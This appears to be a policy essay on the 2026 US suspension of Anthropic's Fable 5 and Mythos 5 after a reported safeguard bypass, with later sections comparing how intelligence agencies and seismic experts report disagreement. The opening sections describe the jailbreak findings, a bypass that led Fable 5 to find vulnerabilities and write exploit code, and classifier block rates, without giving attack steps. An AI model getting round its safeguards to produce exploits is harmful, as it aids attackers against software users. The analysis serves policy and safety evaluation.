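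US export law can treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

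The public had seen very little of the relevant evidence by then. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed a separate bypass soon after the launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Amazon's finding became public only after the order.

| Assessor | Finding about Fable 5's safeguards | Public before the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty testers | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours | Yes, through Anthropic |
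| UK AISI | Progress towards a universal jailbreak | Yes, through Anthropic |
| Amazon | A bypass that let the model identify software flaws | No |
| NSA | Someone could remove the guardrails | No |
| CAISI | Old and new safeguards both "extraordinarily strong" | No, Anthropic reported it on 30 June |

### Whether the bypass worked and whether it added danger

Anthropic and the government agreed on some of the facts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The company's statement on the day of the order had mentioned the vulnerabilities but not this code.

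The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how far the bypass reached. Fox Business, citing administration officials, reported that it gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic said that it reached only the "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that they miss fewer harmful ones. Evaluators could have settled this factual dispute by trying the same method on tasks of increasing difficulty, from routine bug-finding to attacks that only Mythos 5 can carry out, and recording where it stopped working. Neither side published such a test.

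The disagreement over significance was about whether the bypass gave an attacker more help than other models offered. Anthropic tried the report's tasks on weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

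Katie Moussouris, a security specialist and founder of Luta Security, reached a similar view after Anthropic privately showed her Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. The researchers had used software with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, which is weak evidence that the model would find unknown flaws in real systems. Moussouris didn't think the behaviour should count as a bypass, because defenders need a model to do this work every day. She sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, but Anthropic chose her as a reader. She and Anthropic also judged the same document, so their agreement is stronger evidence about the quality of the report than about what Fable 5 could do.

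Their argument shows only that Amazon's report did not demonstrate added danger, which may still have existed. If a test contains only tasks that weak models can do, a strong model will look no more dangerous than a weak one, even if it can also do harder tasks. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but published no results from harder tasks to support this.

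David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, asked how Anthropic could call a bypass not "serious" when it allowed someone to operate what he called a cyber weapon (New Kerala, 2026). He was inferring the danger of the bypass from the power of the underlying model. That follows only if the bypass gave access to the model's most dangerous abilities, which was in dispute.

The reported opinions of CAISI and the NSA are compatible, though they may seem to conflict. The NSA reportedly assessed whether anyone could remove the guardrails, while CAISI judged how strong they were. Guardrails that can be removed only after long effort could fit both descriptions. A minister told only that the guardrails "can be bypassed" would probably decide differently from one told only that they are "extraordinarily strong", even though the agencies do not really disagree.

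### Why the government lifted the controls

Talks moved to Washington on 15 June, when Anthropic staff met researchers from CAISI and officials from the Office of the National Cyber Director. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for organisations on an approved list. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote of "significant progress" and judged that suitable safeguards were in place. He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

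Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. It said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. CAISI had tested the safeguards before and after this change.

The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report, and Anthropic did not say how many attempts it was based on or how the classifier handled variations. The exact rate also matters more than it may appear to. If each attempt has an independent chance f of getting through, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

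1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is about 63% if the classifier blocks 99% of attempts, but about 10% if it blocks 99.9%. Both rates fit the description "99% or better". Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic's monitoring might stop an attacker long before the hundredth, so these figures illustrate how much the result depends on the block rate and are not estimates of the risk.

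The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Moussouris had predicted something like this when she wrote that any attempt at a fix would weaken the model for defenders.

A better classifier can't be the whole reason the government changed its mind. It had no bearing on approved organisations' use of Mythos 5, which was restored first and has its cyber safeguards lifted. According to a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick acted after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and later models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments.

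*Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role in the negotiations, which people familiar with the talks said had reduced friction. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick, in his public explanation, referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Without seeing that evaluation, outsiders cannot tell how much weight he gave to the classifier, CAISI's test or Anthropic's promises.

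The public has not seen the evaluation, the NSA's analysis, the grounds for suspecting Chinese use, or a report by CAISI on its tests. CAISI's favourable opinion is known only through Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in it. The government never said publicly how strong Fable 5's safeguards had to be before it would lift the order.

### The case for speed and the case for a statute

Officials had good reasons to act within hours. Anthropic had warned that the abilities behind Fable 5 could do serious damage, and the model was already available to hundreds of millions of people. A credible company had reported a fault, and the NSA had reportedly confirmed it. The government could also lift a suspension later but could not undo a successful attack on a hospital or a bank.

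Suppose p is the probability that the bypass gives attackers something new, H is the expected harm per day if it does, and C is the cost per day of taking the model away. Suspension is worthwhile as long as

p × H > C

If H is a hundred times C, a probability p of just over 1% is enough to justify a suspension, so officials could reasonably have acted before they knew whether Amazon was right. But by the same reasoning, officials should revise p as test results come in. If the NSA or CAISI had confirmed Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, p should have fallen within days. C was also substantial, because network defenders lost a powerful tool along with everyone else. The case for suspending Fable 5 on Friday night was therefore much stronger than the case for keeping it offline for more than two weeks.

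Officials also said they would have preferred not to use export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026) reports Sacks's claim that the government asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after he refused. Sources close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details of what to fix. A senior official told the same outlet that Anthropic's "recklessness" in its response had led to the controls. If so, the government was reacting to the company's conduct as well as to its model.

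In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It also objected to the implied standard of proof. The company said that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses, so withdrawing a model for each one would stop almost all new releases.

OpenAI complained about a different use of the same informal power. On 26 June, at the administration's request, it released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview open only to government-approved customers. Axios' *Scoop* quotes the company's objection that this "kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default. OpenAI said the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders, foreign partners and others. Both companies wanted formal rules for reviewing new models instead of case-by-case decisions. They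 stood to gain commercially, since predictable reviews make releases easier to plan, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But a statute could also protect the public by requiring officials to state their evidence and reasons.

The restriction on GPT-5.6 was harder to connect to an assessment than the order on Fable 5 was. Two weeks earlier, an administration official had told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. Lutnick wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved GPT-5.6, according to an Axios report quoted in Longer Ramblings' *Fables*. That requirement was a precaution and did not identify a fault in the model. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol did not cover the cyber threats that worried the government.

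### Whether one assessor or several would have changed the order

A standing assessor with access to both models could have run Amazon's tasks on weaker models on the day of the order. Officials would then have known that the report showed nothing new, though not the full extent of the bypass. Anthropic had already tested some of the tasks on GPT-5.5 by Friday evening.

But the NSA was already close to being a single assessor, and as far as the press accounts show, it examined only whether someone could remove the guardrails. Officials would have needed to ask it about uplift as well. Replacing the NSA with CAISI would have made no difference if officials had asked CAISI the same narrow question.

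Separate reports from Amazon, the NSA, CAISI and UK AISI could have made it clear that the evaluators agreed a bypass existed but disagreed about how much it mattered. They could also have made the suspension order more likely. UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak was arguably more alarming than Amazon's finding, because a complete one would have unlocked all of Mythos 5's abilities. An official who read both results might have suspended the model sooner. Neither separate reports nor a single advisory body would have repaired the lack of trust that officials gave as a reason for acting.

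The order's breadth followed from the decision to use export controls, which apply by nationality, and had little to do with how the evaluators worked. Amazon's finding was about Fable 5's safeguards, so it did not explain why trusted organisations had to lose access to Mythos 5. It also gave no reason to treat foreigners differently from Americans, since anyone could have used the bypass. An evaluator could have suggested a narrower remedy, such as passing more coding requests to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready, but the government would have needed a suitable legal power to impose it.

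Having a single assessor would have made the most difference to how long the suspension lasted. On 27 June, Axios reported that other agencies had decided Fable 5 could safely return, while the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to agree. One body with the authority to decide could have removed that wait. This would probably have saved days rather than weeks, because Anthropic also needed time to build the classifier and CAISI needed time to test it. If the NSA had been that body, the change might have saved no time. A rule set in advance for when to lift an order would have helped whichever body did the testing.

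Anthropic has since proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the bypass takes a user beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth: how many different harmful tasks it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation: how much human effort it takes to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

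Several evaluators could score a bypass separately on each criterion and publish the scores together. In June, the scores would probably have differed widely on capability gain and breadth. Officials would have seen that they needed comparisons with other models and tests on harder tasks, and could have commissioned both over the weekend. The proposal's weakness is that companies are drafting the scale that governments might use to judge those companies' products. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic classes the discovery of flaws that other models can already find as lower-risk, a classification that would favour its side of the June dispute.

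### Government review of later models

Trump issued an executive order on 2 June, ten days before his administration imposed a licence on Fable 5. The order expressly disclaimed any authority to require licences or permission for developing or distributing AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Lutnick issued his directive under older export laws. Someone familiar with the episode told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer risk a confrontation with the White House.

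The executive order set up a voluntary review. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, it gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The three agencies were also to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design the terms on which developers would submit one. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for the voluntary framework. The suspension of Fable 5 and the restrictions on GPT-5.6 came before that date, while officials were still working out what a review would involve.

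The review can last up to 30 days. The Associated Press, in Newsday, places this period before a model's public release, whereas Sobhan places it before the model's release to trusted partners. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 both went to approved partners first, so if the Associated Press is right, such partners could be using a model while the government was still testing it.

This process is closer to unified than to separate assessment, because the three agencies that share the work produce one classified set of measurements and one threshold. Other evaluators could not check the tests for a shared error, and a company that disagreed with the result would have trouble explaining why in public. CAISI is not among the three agencies, although Anthropic cited its opinion when Fable 5 returned. The government may have good reasons to keep the tasks secret, but it could still publish its conclusions,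 its confidence level and any dissent among the agencies.

Only Congress could provide the statutory process that Anthropic asked for. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act in June that proposed mandatory independent audits of frontier developers. An audit requirement would give officials more evidence, but would not by itself set rules for when they could withdraw a model or for how long.

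Meanwhile, Anthropic made its own commitments to the US government. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised early access to the model and its safeguards, and technical staff to help government evaluators. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to provide computing power for government tests. These commitments address some of the problems of 12 June, since officials would have a working test set-up before the next warning arrived, but they do not require the government to publish what it finds.

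They also do not extend to other countries' evaluators. Ticong (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. UK AISI was the only evaluator that Anthropic had named as making progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

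## US intelligence estimates on Iraq in 2002 and Abbottabad in 2011

The voluntary review of AI models that the US government set up in 2026 combines the work of three agencies in one classified result. American intelligence agencies have written joint estimates for decades, and two well-documented cases show what can happen to their disagreements. In October 2002 the agencies gave the government a single document on Iraq's weapons that included dissents. In spring 2011 President Barack Obama heard several different probabilities that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan.

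### The Iraq estimate and the aluminium tubes

*IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (Kerr, 2004) explains that a National Intelligence Estimate should be the agencies' most authoritative joint assessment of a subject. An officer of the National Intelligence Council, a small body that coordinates work across the agencies, oversees a draft and sends it to every agency with an interest in the subject. Analysts from those agencies then meet to review it. If they can't agree on a passage, the majority's view goes into the main text, and an agency that objects can state its view under its own name. The heads of the agencies approve the final document.

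A National Intelligence Estimate usually takes months to produce. Senators asked for the Iraq estimate in September 2002, with a vote on war approaching, and the agencies finished it in about three weeks.

In the estimate, the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The nuclear judgement depended mainly on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted the tubes for the rotors of centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for a bomb by spinning it as a gas. But Iraq already used similar tubes for artillery rockets. The agencies took three positions.

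| | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? | What were the tubes for? |
|---|---|---|
| Most agencies, including the CIA | Yes | Centrifuges |
| Energy Department | Yes | Probably not the nuclear programme |
| State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) | Not enough evidence to say | Most likely artillery rockets |

INR worded its dissent cautiously. It wrote that Iraq might be pursuing a nuclear programme, but that the evidence was "inadequate to support such a judgment". The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, has reproduced the passage.

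The Energy Department, whose laboratories had the government's best knowledge of centrifuges, rejected the main evidence for the nuclear judgement but accepted the judgement itself. METR similarly agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but not with the argument for it. METR, however, named the other evidence that had persuaded it. An Energy Department analyst later explained the department's position to the commission on weapons intelligence led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, which reported in 2005. According to the Arms Control Association, the analyst said that the department had supported the judgement because it did not want to oppose it before the war. Anyone who counted agencies would have put Energy with the majority on the nuclear judgement, which mattered most.

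The two agencies' dissents on the tubes also amounted to one technical analysis, because INR had no centrifuge engineers of its own and relied on Energy's experts. INR's separate contribution was its doubt about the rest of the nuclear case.

### Where the dissents went

The classified estimate kept the dissents. Its opening summary included a sentence on the Energy Department's view of the tubes and ended with a passage on INR's alternative view of the nuclear programme. INR's detailed argument about the tubes appeared about sixty pages later, in an annex.

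President George W. Bush also received a one-page summary. It recorded that both Energy and State dissented on the tubes, according to a *National Journal* article that Leading to War reproduces. The White House refused to declassify the summary or give it to congressional committees. The president could therefore have learned of the dispute from a single page, so omission from the document does not explain why the dissents failed.

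The Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a private research group, found that when senior officials first spoke publicly about the tubes in early September 2002, before the estimate existed, they spoke as if no one disagreed. After the institute revealed that well-qualified analysts did disagree, the administration admitted the disagreement but tried to discredit their analysis.

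On 4 October, the CIA published an unclassified paper based on the estimate. It attributed the centrifuge theory to "most" intelligence specialists and the conventional-weapons theory to "some". The paper did not name the dissenting agencies, so readers could not tell that "some" included the government's leading centrifuge experts. The Senate Intelligence Committee later criticised this omission and also found that the CIA had misrepresented the agencies' judgements by cutting phrases such as "we judge", which had marked them as opinions.

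On 10 October the House of Representatives voted to authorise war, and the Senate did the same early the next morning. Members could read the full classified estimate, but only under guard. Congressional aides later told *The Washington Post* that no more than six senators had read beyond its five-page summary. Many members probably relied on that summary, briefings or the public paper. The summary included the dissents, but the public paper had reduced them to one word and did not name the dissenters.

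### What the investigators found

After the invasion, inspectors found no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programme of the kind the agencies had described. In July 2004, the Senate committee published a 511-page report on the estimate. It found the main judgements either overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence, and it blamed poor analytical methods in particular, according to PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004). The Silberman-Robb commission confirmed that the dissenters had been right about the tubes. OnTheIssues (2005) reproduces its finding that the nuclear judgement "hinged chiefly" on the tubes and that most agencies had misjudged their purpose.

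Congress might well have voted the same way even if every member had read INR's view. No agency dissented from the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so a senator who sided with INR on every disputed point would still have thought that Iraq had banned weapons. Recording dissent helps only when an agency disagrees, and on this question the agencies were all wrong because they shared the same assumptions and much of the same bad information.

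The Silberman-Robb commission found no evidence that politicians had pushed the agencies towards their conclusions, but it did find that analysts worked in an environment that discouraged scepticism. Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) compared the estimate with earlier, milder assessments of Iraq and concluded that the sudden change suggested undue political influence but did not prove it. These findings are compatible, because Energy Department staff could have kept quiet without an order if they already knew that the government was preparing for war.

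### Directive 203: probability and confidence

Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee the agencies. The National Intelligence University traces part of the act to the Iraq estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act requires someone to check whether analysts express their uncertainty properly. The agencies set detailed rules for this in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which they issued in 2007 and rewrote as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015).

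Analysts must now describe how good their sources are, including whether a source might be biased, out of date or part of a deception. They must distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgements. If an argument depends on one assumption, they should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. In 2002 that would have meant telling readers how much of the nuclear judgement would still hold if the tubes were for rockets.

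The directive also fixes the meaning of probability words. Analysts choose one of two sets of terms.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
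| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

These ranges stop one reader from taking "unlikely" to mean 5% while another takes it to mean 40%, although the two could still take it to mean 21% and 44%. The ranges are least useful for rare disasters. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, objected to an older version of the scale because "remote" could mean one in ten or one in a million. The 2015 ranges exclude one in ten from "remote" but have no term for anything below 1%. A government facing the possible loss of a million lives needs to know whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

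A confidence level describes how good the evidence behind an estimate is, whatever the probability. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can give a 50% chance of heads with high confidence. Someone who knows nothing about two football teams might also give each a 50% chance of winning, but with low confidence, because news of an injured player could change the estimate a lot. To keep the two ideas separate, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

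The original directive required confidence levels without defining them, so agencies used the term differently, as the National Intelligence University found. The 2015 version lists what confidence can depend on, such as the quantity and quality of sources and how well the analysts understand the subject, but it still doesn't define the boundary between low and moderate confidence. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define "confidence".

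Under the directive, analysts should fully consider significant differences in judgment, such as those between two agencies, and bring them to their readers' attention. The directive does not specify where in a document these differences should appear, or require a public version to include them.

### The origin of Covid-19

The assessments of how Covid-19 began use the newer format. In 2021 President Joe Biden gave the agencies 90 days to update their view, and ODNI published a summary that August and a longer version in October (ODNI, 2021). ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021) first lists what the agencies agreed on, for example that China had not developed the virus as a weapon. It then describes their disagreement over whether the first person caught it naturally from an animal or through an incident connected with a laboratory.

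| | Natural exposure | Laboratory-associated incident | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, low confidence | One agency (the FBI), moderate confidence | Three agencies |
| 2023 | Four agencies and the council | FBI, moderate; Energy Department, low | Two agencies |
| January 2025 | Four agencies and the council | FBI, moderate; Energy and CIA, low | One agency |

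The 2021 assessment did not name the FBI, which later identified itself. The 2023 row is based on ProPublica, and the number of undecided agencies in the last two rows is based on the assumption that only the Department of Energy and the CIA changed their positions.

Readers in 2021 learned far more from this than the public had learned from "most" and "some" in 2002. The agencies also explained why they disagreed. Those that favoured a natural origin gave weight to earlier outbreaks that came from animals, to the many people in China who handle wildlife, and to signs that officials had not known of the virus in advance. The agency that favoured a laboratory incident gave weight to the risks of coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

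To try to settle the question, the agencies' analysts had spent two days in June checking whether individual intelligence reports fitted each explanation. Most fitted both, and the analysts judged the rest unreliable. Before drafting began, they also held a debate in which teams argued for each side.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, shows why none of this produced agreement:

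odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the virus came from a laboratory ÷ probability of the evidence if it came from an animal)

If the evidence fits both explanations equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. An analyst who starts from the history of animal outbreaks will still favour animals, and one who starts from the risky research in Wuhan will still favour the laboratory. More meetings about the same reports can't resolve their disagreement, but new evidence could. The agencies listed what they needed, such as information on the earliest patients or proof that a Wuhan laboratory had held the virus or a close ancestor of it.

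The format also has weaknesses. The agencies gave no probabilities for the two explanations. They used the phrase "most likely", which is not one of the directive's terms and, with two explanations, could mean 51% or 90%. They also broke the directive's rule against stating confidence and likelihood in the same sentence. Most of them assessed "with low confidence" that the virus "probably" was not genetically engineered, and a reader can't tell whether the low confidence is meant to weaken the "probably".

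A bare list of positions can also make it look as if an agency changed its view because of new evidence. The CIA came to favour the laboratory explanation in January 2025 without any new intelligence, according to Fortune (2025). It had finished its report under the Biden administration, and the new director, John Ratcliffe, released it two days after he was sworn in. Hart (2026), in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter that favours the laboratory explanation, stresses that every agency known to have changed its view has moved towards that explanation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one of the two agencies, the CIA, changed its view after weighing old information differently.

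Hart also quotes a National Intelligence Council memo from that month, which confirms that the council and the other four agencies had not changed their positions. U.S. Right to Know, the campaign group that obtained the memo, reports in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* that officials were still planning an independent panel of outside experts.

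Politicians can still speak as if the question were closed even when a split is clearly recorded. Hart counts the White House among those who now hold that the virus came from a laboratory. Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, went further in ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, where she accused Anthony Fauci, the former head of the government's infectious-disease institute, of influencing and manipulating the agencies' assessments. Her accusation concerns how analysts reached their conclusions, which a list of those conclusions can't show.

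### Several estimates for one president

In 2011 nobody combined the views on Abbottabad before they reached the president. American intelligence officers had followed a man they believed to be bin Laden's former courier to a large walled compound. The person living there might have been bin Laden, another terrorist, a drug dealer or some other rich person who valued privacy.

Friedman and Zeckhauser reconstruct the discussion from journalists' accounts. At a meeting in March 2011, the leader of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was in Abbottabad at 95%. Most people put it at about 80%, and Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said 60%. Estimates as low as 40% or 30% came from a "Red Team" whose job was to argue against the evidence.

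Obama complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion" and that his advisers were offering "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". He concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

Friedman and Zeckhauser think he should have received one figure. They ask the reader to imagine two urns of marbles, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. You win a prize if you draw a red marble, but you don't know which urn is which. Your chance of winning is

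½ × 40% + ½ × 80% = 60%

Anyone who bets as if the chance were 50% is treating the first urn as more likely without reason. They argue that a president who hears several equally credible probabilities should likewise act on their average, which for 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%. More credible estimates should count for more, but the result is still a single figure. A decision-maker who receives only a range has to work out such a figure alone, even if he doesn't notice doing so.

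Obama in effect gave most weight to the lowest estimates when he settled on 50%. Friedman said in an interview with WUSF (2014) that these were also the least credible, because the Red Team had been told to be sceptical. He and Zeckhauser suspect the common habits of shading probabilities towards caution and falling back on 50/50 when a question seems complicated.

They accept that a president may be cautious, but argue that the caution belongs in his judgement of the consequences. If advisers build caution into their probability estimates instead, it lowers some estimates and raises others. A cautious adviser would understate the chance that bin Laden was in the compound, to avoid a pointless raid, but overstate the chance of a terrorist attack, to avoid missing one. The president would then be unable to tell how much the adviser's caution had changed either estimate.

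### What a combined figure hides

The single figure of 69% has a serious drawback. It leaves out why the advisers disagreed, so it would not have prompted Obama to question their reasoning. Morell said that everyone was looking at the same intelligence and that the differences came from past experience. He had worked on the Iraq weapons estimates nine years earlier, and this had made him wary of drawing firm conclusions from partial evidence. Knowing this, Obama could have asked him how closely the two cases resembled each other, and then decided for himself whether the lesson applied. He could also have asked the Red Team which alternative explanation it found most convincing.

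The figure also depends on the choices of whoever calculates it. If the Red Team's estimate was 30% rather than 40%, the average falls to 66%. If the Red Team is left out because its job was to be sceptical, the average rises to 78%. Other rules for combining the estimates would give still other results.

Averaging works badly if the advisers have different information. In an example from Friedman and Zeckhauser, two analysts both start with a 5% estimate that one country will attack its neighbour this year. The first learns that the country is secretly importing weapons and raises her estimate to 30%. The second learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises his to 40%. The average is 35%, but Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that both analysts would presumably go higher if they pooled what they knew.

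A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. By Bayes' rule, the first analyst's news multiplied those odds by about 8.1 and the second's by about 12.7. If the two pieces of news are independent, someone who has both should multiply the odds by about 103, which gives 5.4 to 1, or 84%. A president told 35% would be badly misled, although neither analyst had made a mistake.

Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that analysts should share all their evidence before making estimates, and that analysts are better placed than a president to decide whose opinion deserves more weight. Both points are reasonable, but neither requires hiding the individual estimates. Advisers could give the president the combined figure first, followed by each estimate and the main reason for it. Friedman and Zeckhauser would probably object that this tempts him back towards 50/50. That is a real risk, but the Iraq estimate shows the risk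 of reporting only a combined figure. A combined probability from all the agencies in 2002 would have been high, and it would have hidden the Energy Department's objection to the main evidence.

### When a disagreement changes the decision

Whether a disagreement deserves a president's time depends on what he has to decide. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would avert if the threat is real, and p the probability that it is real. As with the suspension of Claude Fable 5, acting is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, which gives a threshold for p:

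p > C/L

The rule assumes that action always succeeds and costs the same whether or not the threat is real. If a raid has only a 75% chance of success, the threshold rises to C/(0.75 × L).

For Abbottabad, C would include the danger to the troops, the damage to relations with Pakistan and the political consequences of failure. Kay recalls in *The Point Of Probabilities* that Obama knew a failed attempt to rescue hostages from Tehran may have kept Jimmy Carter from winning a second term. L would be the harm from leaving bin Laden free. Nobody published values for either, so the numbers below are invented.

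Suppose L is 100 and C is 25. The threshold is then 25%, and every estimate Obama heard was above it, even the Red Team's 30%, so the advisers' disagreement doesn't affect the decision and he doesn't need to resolve it.

Now suppose C is 65, so the threshold is 65%. The decision then depends on which estimate the president uses. Morell's 60% and the Red Team's estimates are too low to justify a raid, while 80% and 95% are high enough. Obama would call off the raid on his own estimate of 50% but go ahead on the combined estimate of 69%. If C were 70, the method of combining the estimates would also matter, because 69% is just below the threshold and the 78% that leaves out the Red Team is above it. In these cases the president should ask what the estimates are based on before he chooses.

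Obama ordered the raid, and American forces found and killed bin Laden in the compound. If he believed the odds were 50/50 and reasoned in this way, his threshold must have been below 50%. So although the debate confused him, the higher estimate of 69% that Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend probably wouldn't have changed his decision. As they point out, this doesn't show that the process was sound, because a poor process can still lead to a good result.

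The rule is harder to apply to Iraq. In its dissent, INR assessed the evidence but gave no probability. A senator who accepted the dissent could have put the chance of an active nuclear programme at 10% or 60%, and those figures might have led to opposite votes. The value of C was also in dispute, since the cost of a war is much harder to predict than that of a raid.

Leaders can often wait for more information too, which is where a confidence level should help. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that analysts replace "low" or "high" confidence with a statement of how far their estimate might move within a set time. They call this its responsiveness. They describe three imaginary reports to Obama in April 2011, all of which start from a 70% chance that bin Laden is in the compound:

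- No new information is coming. After a month of further study, the estimate is equally likely to be 60%, 70% or 80%.
- Some information is coming. There is a 75% chance that the estimate rises to 80%, a 20% chance that it falls to 50%, and a 5% chance that analysts learn he is definitely not there.
- Decisive information may be coming. There is a 35% chance of learning that he is definitely there, a 15% chance of learning that he isn't, and a 50% chance that the estimate stays at 70%.

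Waiting is useful only if the new estimate might fall below the threshold and lead the president to call off the raid. If the estimate falls to q, calling off the raid saves C − q × L. With C at 65 and L at 100, the expected saving is ⅓ × (65 − 60), or about 1.7, in the first case; 0.20 × (65 − 50) + 0.05 × 65, or about 6.3, in the second; and 0.15 × 65, or about 9.8, in the third.

The president has to weigh this against the harm from delay, mainly the risk that bin Laden learns someone is watching him and leaves. If the harm from a month's delay is 5 on the same scale, he should order the raid at once in the first case and wait in the other two, although his advisers would have told him "70%" in all three.

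## Two teams' earthquake estimates for US nuclear plants

Earthquake specialists often disagree about events so rare that nobody will soon find out who was right, whereas a raid could settle the disagreement among Obama's advisers. In the 1980s two American teams estimated how likely strong shaking was at the same nuclear plants. Their mean estimates were far apart, but their medians were much closer. Attempts to explain the difference led to a formal procedure for using the judgments of experts who disagree.

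### What Livermore and EPRI estimated

Both teams did a probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which estimates the chance each year that an earthquake will shake a site harder than a given amount. Engineers often measure shaking as peak ground acceleration, in multiples of g, the acceleration due to gravity. The analysis produces a curve showing that the chance falls as the shaking gets stronger. For example, a site might have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of shaking above 0.1g and a one-in-fifty-thousand chance above 0.5g.

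To calculate the curve, a team needs to know where earthquakes start, how often each size occurs and how much of the shaking reaches the site. None of this is well known for the eastern United States because large earthquakes are rare there. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) explain that specialists can legitimately interpret the limited evidence in quite different ways.

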